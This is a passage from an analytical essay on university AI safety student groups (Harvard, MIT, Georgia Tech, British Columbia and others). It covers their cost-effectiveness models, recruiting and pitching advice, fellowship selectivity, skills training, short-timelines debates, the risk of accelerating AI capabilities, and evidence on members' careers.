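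Assumptions about relevance can change the answer even more. Suppose a student has a 10% chance of moving from irrelevant research to work 100 times as relevant as adversarial robustness. The expected gain is 10 times the relevance of adversarial robustness, the same as for a 1% chance of moving to work 1,000 times as relevant. People who work on AI safety disagree about both the probabilities and the relevance values, and two plausible views can give totals that differ by a factor of 1,000, for example 140 QARYs per $1 million under one and 0.14 under the other.

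The ranking is less fragile than the totals, because someone who thinks all technical safety research is worth a hundredth of what CAIS assumes would lower the estimates for the scientist and the students equally. The ranking changes if the students are likely to choose better or worse subjects than the scientist, or if a club rarely changes what students work on. HAIST's surveys are too weak to establish how often a club does that.

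The model also counts only technical research, so students from the Harvard and MIT groups who go into AI policy add nothing to the result. In its illustrative scenarios, unhelpful research has a relevance of zero rather than a negative value, so a student who goes on to make AI more powerful isn't counted as a loss. The real groups may also have become more expensive than the imaginary one. If a group costing $585,000 a year produced the same 50 QARYs, the result would fall from 140 to about 85 QARYs per $1 million, although a bigger budget might also reach more students.

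Most of CAIS's inputs were quick guesses by its staff and by people who run such programmes, and CAIS intended the model only as an aid to decisions. The model is a reasonable basis for funders to consider student groups alongside research grants, but I wouldn't put much weight on the difference between 140 and 170.

### The two groups in 2025 and 2026

The groups are still closely connected. According to MIT AI Alignment's *About MAIA*, CBAI is MAIA's parent organization and supports both groups, and Coefficient Giving still funds MAIA. MAIA sends students interested in policy to AISST's fellowship. It also runs bootcamps with CBAI outside term time, as the founders had planned to do in January 2023. Applicants need only be comfortable with Python programming and basic linear algebra, and the bootcamps are meant to teach them to reproduce published machine-learning papers.

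MAIA no longer looks like the weaker of the two groups. It reports more than 300 active members, while AISST had around 95 in 2025. The figures are hard to compare because MAIA also admits people from outside MIT, and its entry in MIT's club directory lists only 127 members.

The retreats have become joint weekend workshops, held every semester. CAIAC's *News* page describes one in Essex, Massachusetts, in April 2025, with students from Harvard, MIT, Columbia, Boston University and Georgia Tech. One of the speakers was Sam Marks, who had organized the first introductory fellowship and by then worked at Anthropic. CAIAC also lists Nadeau and Jeyapragasan as speakers at OASIS, another AI safety event, that August.

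In *Are we cooked?*, edwardf8 (2026), a student from Carnegie Mellon, describes the workshop of late March 2026. In one session, a researcher from Anthropic asked the audience how likely AI was to kill more than a billion people under various kinds of regulation. Many of the talks suggested that AI might automate research within two or three years. The student, who wanted an academic career and distrusted AI companies, talked to people one day from ten in the morning until five the next morning, and argued about timelines on the bus home.

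This is one person's account, but it doesn't come from an organizer, and it describes a smaller change than the 2022 reports might suggest. The student came away taking the possibility of imminent superintelligence more seriously and understanding why some people choose to work at the big AI companies. The student still planned to go to graduate school, but now worried about whether an academic could have enough impact in the time available.

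## What the organizers concluded, and what other groups found

The Harvard and MIT organizers based the lessons they published in December 2022 on one semester at two unusually well-funded clubs. Organizers at other universities have since tried similar things, often with less money and fewer experienced people. In August 2024, about 15 of them voted on a list of claims about organizing, in the same poll where they supported in-session reading.

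### How to pitch the group

In the *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment*, HAIST's organizers had recommended pitching alignment mainly as an interesting technical problem. In the 2024 poll, organizers agreed by 9 votes to 0.5 that advertising should explicitly mention existential or catastrophic risks.

A group can follow both pieces of advice. An email could open with a puzzle about neural networks and then explain that solving it might help prevent a catastrophe. HAIST's organizers were deciding what to put first, and they also thought it important for members to discuss what advanced AI could mean for humanity. The organizers in 2024 wanted groups to be open about the danger but were flexible about the wording, and accepted "risks from advanced AI". Most of them also didn't want to sound too alarming, and they rejected, by 8 votes to 3.5, the claim that outreach should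 be as truthful as possible even if that means being "doomy".

Stanford's group used a blunter pitch in the autumn of HAIST's big expansion. *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (Anchorage Daily News, 2023) describes an email in which the group's organizer, Gabriel Mukobi, warned students of "human extinction or our permanent disempowerment" and offered them free boba tea. About 100 students had completed the group's discussion courses by the following summer. So HAIST's numbers don't show that a group has to lead with the technical side to attract people.

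Being vague about the risks seems to work worse. At the University of British Columbia, Lucy and Josh started with a broad definition of AI safety that included bias, misinformation and deepfakes as well as extinction. People interested in present-day problems consistently outnumbered those worried about extinction, which led to a "tug-of-war" over what the group should discuss. The founders now advise groups that care most about catastrophes to start small, establish that focus, and only then expand.

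Many of AI safety's critics would side with the majority of those members. Timnit Gebru, who used to co-lead Google's ethical AI team, told the Anchorage Daily News that the conversation about AI had been "hijacked". Gebru and other AI ethicists argue that talk of extinction distracts from existing harms, such as racist algorithms that decide who gets a mortgage. A spokesperson for Open Philanthropy replied that both kinds of harm come from AI systems not behaving as their programmers intended. Organizers in the 2024 poll were happy to work with AI ethics clubs, by 8 votes to 0.5, but wary of joint introductory courses that would dilute their focus.

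HAIST's organizers wanted to get to the technical material sooner, but Georgia Tech's AI Safety Initiative is rewriting its course to spend more time on strategy and on why AI safety matters. Its *Retrospective 2025-2026* reports that audiences found talks about individual technical papers narrow and hard to follow. The two groups may have reached different conclusions because they were teaching different students. HAIST had recruited from advanced mathematics and computer science classes, after a semester in which other students had already made the case for worrying about existential risk.

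### Whom to recruit

HAIST and MAIA advertised on the mailing lists and Slack channels of those advanced classes. They also asked members to message friends directly, including people they did problem sets with. Other groups got more applicants from mass advertising than from personal contact. Lucy and Josh found that department newsletters worked best. Yixiong and Parv, in *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building* (2025), ranked mailing lists for particular majors and degree levels as Georgia Tech's best outreach method, ahead of campus screens and word of mouth.

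Personal contact seems more useful for finding future organizers. Yixiong had dinner with Parv, who is now chief of staff at METR, and made him an organizer within about a week. Georgia Tech's AI Safety Initiative says one-to-one conversations are probably the most neglected tool groups have. It explains that a student deciding whether to change careers has particular doubts that a lecture won't address.

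The organizers polled in 2024 agreed by 9 to 2 that introductory fellowships should be selective, for example by accepting fewer than half of applicants. HAIST and MAIA had been less selective in 2022, enrolling about 130 of 230 applicants, or 57%. Georgia Tech's figures give selectivity some support. Over 2025–26, its policy fellowship accepted 36% of applicants, and the fellowship's groups ended at about 85% of their starting size. Its technical fellowship accepted 53%, and those groups shrank by half. But the subject may matter more than the admission rate, because HAIST and MAIA's governance groups also kept nearly everyone.

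Georgia Tech's organizers said they had missed several great applicants in the autumn because they lacked space. They think selection is noisy enough that groups should run more fellowships whenever they have promising applicants.

Organizers voted 9 to 3 against choosing talent over motivation. The poll's example was rejecting a highly motivated student from a technical fellowship for having no experience in computer science or machine learning. Every organizer wanted to discuss this question. HAIST had looked for both qualities and introduced participants who had both to leading researchers. A small group may not have enough applicants to require both.

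HAIST's organizers also credited experienced facilitators, most of whom they had confirmed over the summer, for much of the quality of their discussions. Fellows at Georgia Tech likewise said that knowing about AI safety and being good with people were among the most useful traits in a facilitator. Yixiong and Parv think it is worth paying to get such facilitators.

### Newcomers and existing members

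In the *Update*, the organizers regretted spending so much of the autumn on newcomers. Most full members were too busy for the research programme and not experienced enough to facilitate, so the weekly meetings and end-of-term retreats were their only real activities. Even the weekly readings were improvised. Someone would suggest a paper in the group chat, often one that had come out that week.

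One HAIST organizer advised the new group at the University of Southern California to teach machine-learning skills instead of running student research projects, because the group seemed to lack experienced mentors. Students rarely get far with projects they invent themselves, and a badly supervised project can put them off the field. The organizer saw student research mainly as a way to build skills, and thought skills training was almost as valuable and much easier to do well.

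Later groups' experience supports the warning about research. In the 2024 poll, organizers agreed only by 7 to 5 that projects were a good next step after an introductory course. At Georgia Tech, organizers supervised six projects themselves and expect two to produce something publishable, both much later than planned. When they instead encouraged fellows to propose their own ideas and offered to help them find mentors, nobody pursued a project. In British Columbia, an optional project during reading break produced nothing, and only two people came to a one-day event held the week before finals.

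Skills training was also difficult. In spring 2025, the Georgia Tech group started study groups to work through ARENA, a demanding set of programming exercises for future alignment researchers. Most of the first eight participants planned to work full-time in AI safety. But only two of the roughly 40 people who took part still work with the Georgia Tech group, which has ended the programme. The organizers concluded that a demanding curriculum needs close contact with participants. They now run self-contained workshops of two or three hours.

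The British Columbia group used the same exercises and had little dropout. Its 15 participants met in person for four hours a week, with dinner and help from Justice, a PhD student. They still got only halfway through the opening chapter in seven weeks. Justice thought eight hours on a Saturday or Sunday would have been more productive than a Thursday evening after lectures. Most organizers in 2024 similarly preferred a few long sessions to short weekly ones.

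Approaching professors might make the shortage of mentors easier to fix. When Mukobi announced Stanford's group in 2022, he planned to avoid targeted outreach to "unaligned AI professors", partly to protect the group's reputation. By 2024, organizers agreed 8 to 3 that most groups weren't doing enough to reach faculty. Georgia Tech's organizers met about eight new professors in 2025–26 and gained several research projects and a free conference room. More than six faculty members have also said they will contribute to a planned AI safety research centre.

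### What a smaller group can copy

More than a dozen people each spent over ten hours a week on HAIST and MAIA. If they kept this up for three months, they put in more than 1,500 hours, or about 12 for each of the 130 fellows. Those hours also covered opening an office and running two retreats. A student in Christchurch, New Zealand, estimated in *I made an AI safety fellowship. What I wish I knew* that an eight-week course for about nine people had taken roughly 150 hours, or 17 per participant. A small course takes far less time in total, but the time per participant is still substantial.

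The *Update* advised smaller groups to make one or two core programmes great before expanding. Lucy and Josh learned this from experience. They had hoped to get one to three students excited about AI safety, but more than 50 people came to their launch event. They then tried to do too much, running four introductory groups, a weekly policy reading group and a discussion group in their first semester. The policy group took its facilitators two to four hours a week to prepare and drew about five people. The discussion group's members had such different views that its founders now recommend holding a social instead.

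The introductory course transferred best to other groups. The founders in British Columbia used an existing textbook, had participants read during the meeting, and served dinners costing 10 to 13 Canadian dollars a person. None of this required HAIST's office or its access to PhD students. The founders thought attendance held up well compared with other groups.

The course's impact is less clear. About 50 people took part in the group's programmes in its first year, and the founders know of about seven former participants who now work in AI safety. In the founders' survey of career intentions, the average rose only from 3.41 to 3.69 out of 5 between the first session and the last, and the median stayed at 3.5. Lucy and Josh concluded that organizing a group "doesn't reliably change students' career plans", although it had connected them to the field.

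The reasons Josh suggested were that paid jobs in AI safety are scarce and competitive, that there are few researchers or employers nearby, and that some students have families or finances that make an uncertain career a bad idea. Harvard students can see former members with good jobs in the field, and can meet some of them at retreats. A group in a city without an AI safety community can use Harvard's reading list, but it doesn't have the same contacts.

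### Is there still time to train undergraduates?

*The Short Timelines Strategy for AI Safety University Groups* (2025) argues that human safety researchers will be largely obsolete once AI can do nearly all remote jobs, so groups should prioritize people who can contribute within two or three years. Yixiong and Parv reached a similar conclusion at Georgia Tech. They estimated that a good first-year student needs at least two years to become skilled enough for industry, while most graduate students only need to redirect their research. They planned to spend less time training new undergraduates, who they thought would soon learn the same skills elsewhere.

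An organizer at the University of Chicago disagreed in the comments. The group there gives beginners their first research experience, which the organizer thought could get them a job in AI safety about a year sooner, though still at least three years from now. That is too slow if transformative AI arrives very soon. But student groups can achieve much more if it is at least five years away, so the organizer thought it made sense for them to plan for that case. The organizer admitted to being biased, having always thought short timelines less likely than most other organizers did. Yixiong and Parv replied that nearly all the undergraduates who wanted to do research with them already had some exposure to research. They thought helping a student publish a first paper on AI safety was more valuable.

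Another reader questioned whether graduate students are the better choice even over two years, since people with little experience in AI safety have often produced some of its best work.

Georgia Tech's admissions that autumn were consistent with its plan. The organizers accepted 27% of undergraduate applicants to the technical fellowship, compared with 53% of master's students and 45% of PhD students. In spring, with fewer applicants and more places, they accepted 76% of both undergraduates and master's students. They seem to have favoured older students mainly when places were scarce, although the older applicants may simply have been better prepared.

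Kairos (2026), a non-profit that funds and advises student groups, now estimates that the best early-career people take five to nine months to have an impact, down from its earlier estimate of one to three years. It attributes the change mainly to a greater sense of urgency, which has led some people to leave university or well-paid jobs. These figures cover only those Kairos considers most promising, perhaps the top 30% of its student organizers, so they are weak evidence about ordinary members of reading groups. Kairos also has a stake in this conclusion because it has just raised $50 million to expand its training programmes.

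### The risk of speeding up AI

HAIST's founders worried from the beginning that they might increase the risks from AI. In the 2022 announcement, Davies acknowledged that students the club introduced to AI could later help deploy harmful systems, and that speeding up the arrival of AGI would carry serious risks. As a precaution, the group aimed its skills training at students who had already completed an introductory course on the dangers.

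The organizer who advised the group in Southern California had noticed that many of the people attracted to HAIST and MAIA's research programme didn't seem to care much about safety. A course that covers safety first gives these students a chance to leave or change their minds before they receive technical training.

Oxford's group had the same worry and put research projects after a reading course. An organizer there explained in the comments on *AI safety groups should imitate career development clubs* that projects are so popular with machine-learning students that offering them first would make it hard to tell who cared about safety. The essay recommends the model of ML @ Berkeley, a machine-learning club whose 50 members put in 15 hours a week and which accepts about 7% of applicants. The essay's author suggested a technical training course instead of the reading course, during which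 organizers could learn participants' motives. That would filter people before they joined a project, but only after the group had taught them some technical skills.

No filter is perfect, so a group that trains safety researchers may also train some capabilities researchers by accident. In the comments on Kairos's announcement, someone who runs a university group argued that even one capabilities researcher for every safety researcher would probably be worth it, because far fewer people work on safety. For example, if there are 900 capabilities researchers and 100 safety researchers, a programme that adds ten of each increases safety research by 10% and capabilities research by only about 1%.

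Another commenter wasn't convinced, and described a hypothetical in which AI companies need one safety researcher for every nine capabilities researchers to maintain their current speed, and high pay attracts plenty of people to the capabilities jobs. Ten more safety researchers would then let the companies use 90 more capabilities researchers. On this view, even a programme that trained only safety researchers could speed up AI.

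The disagreement depends on whether a lack of safety work is holding companies back. If it isn't, the first argument is stronger. The person defending Kairos thought its ratio was much better than one to one but gave no figures. The ratio would be hard to measure anyway, because people disagree about whether a safety job at a leading AI company slows the race or helps the company win it.

### Where members went

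*AISST's 2024 Summer in Research* (2024) lists more than 24 papers and policy works that members of Harvard's AI Safety Student Team had released since the start of June. Rowan Wang, an undergraduate in the class of 2027, contributed to two papers on making language models resist attacks, including attempts to remove their safeguards by further training. Carson Ezell, another undergraduate, was a first author of a paper arguing that outside auditors can't properly judge an AI system if they see only its inputs and outputs.

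The list is less useful as evidence of what the club achieved. It includes work by Sam Marks, who already had a PhD and a job at Anthropic, and by a member who had just completed a doctorate at the University of Michigan. Three of the papers, by a Harvard postdoc, concern uncertainty in methods used for MRI scans. The AI Safety Student Team said that many members arrive ready to contribute, while others learn through its programmes, but it didn't say which papers came from which group.

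Lists of jobs have the same problem. More than 15 members of Georgia Tech's group obtained paid fellowships or full-time roles in AI safety in 2025–26, but the organizers observed that almost everyone who completed a competitive fellowship, or was likely to stay in the field, had shown an interest early on. The group may have been good at finding people already leaning towards AI safety. It could still have helped them enter the field sooner, and it seems to have done more for at least one reader, who commented that the group had played a substantial role in introducing them to existential risks, which eventually led to a full-time career in safety.

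Kairos counted about 80 people who took full-time jobs at core AI safety organizations after taking part in its programmes. It used an AI agent to search for former participants, then checked each result by hand. Kairos believes it deserves most of the credit for a large fraction of these careers, partly because many of the people had no contact with any other AI safety programme. This is better evidence of its influence than a list of names alone, but it doesn't show what those people would have done if Kairos had turned them down.

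In the AI Safety Seeding Initiative's *Help us launch AI safety university groups*, founders of other university groups describe AISST and MAIA as two of the field's strongest sources of talent. They cite a 2023 survey in which people working on catastrophic risks named university groups more often than any other influence on their careers. Such a survey reaches only people who ended up in the field, so it can't show how many students attended a group and then did something else, or how many of those who stayed would have entered the field anyway.

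The clearest successes are often the organizers themselves. Wu, Marks and Nadeau all helped to run HAIST or its programmes before taking jobs in the field, and Parv did the same at Georgia Tech. Organizing may have given them contacts and credibility, but people willing to give ten hours a week to a safety club would probably have worked on safety anyway. One former organizer, commenting on *The Short Timelines Strategy for AI Safety University Groups*, regretted much of the time spent starting a club because it had delayed learning to do direct work.

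A group with more applicants than places could get better evidence by following the people it narrowly rejects. Georgia Tech turned away about 90 applicants to its technical fellowship in autumn 2025, including some it considered great. If the strongest rejected applicants end up in AI safety at the same rate as similar people it admitted, the fellowship probably isn't changing many careers.
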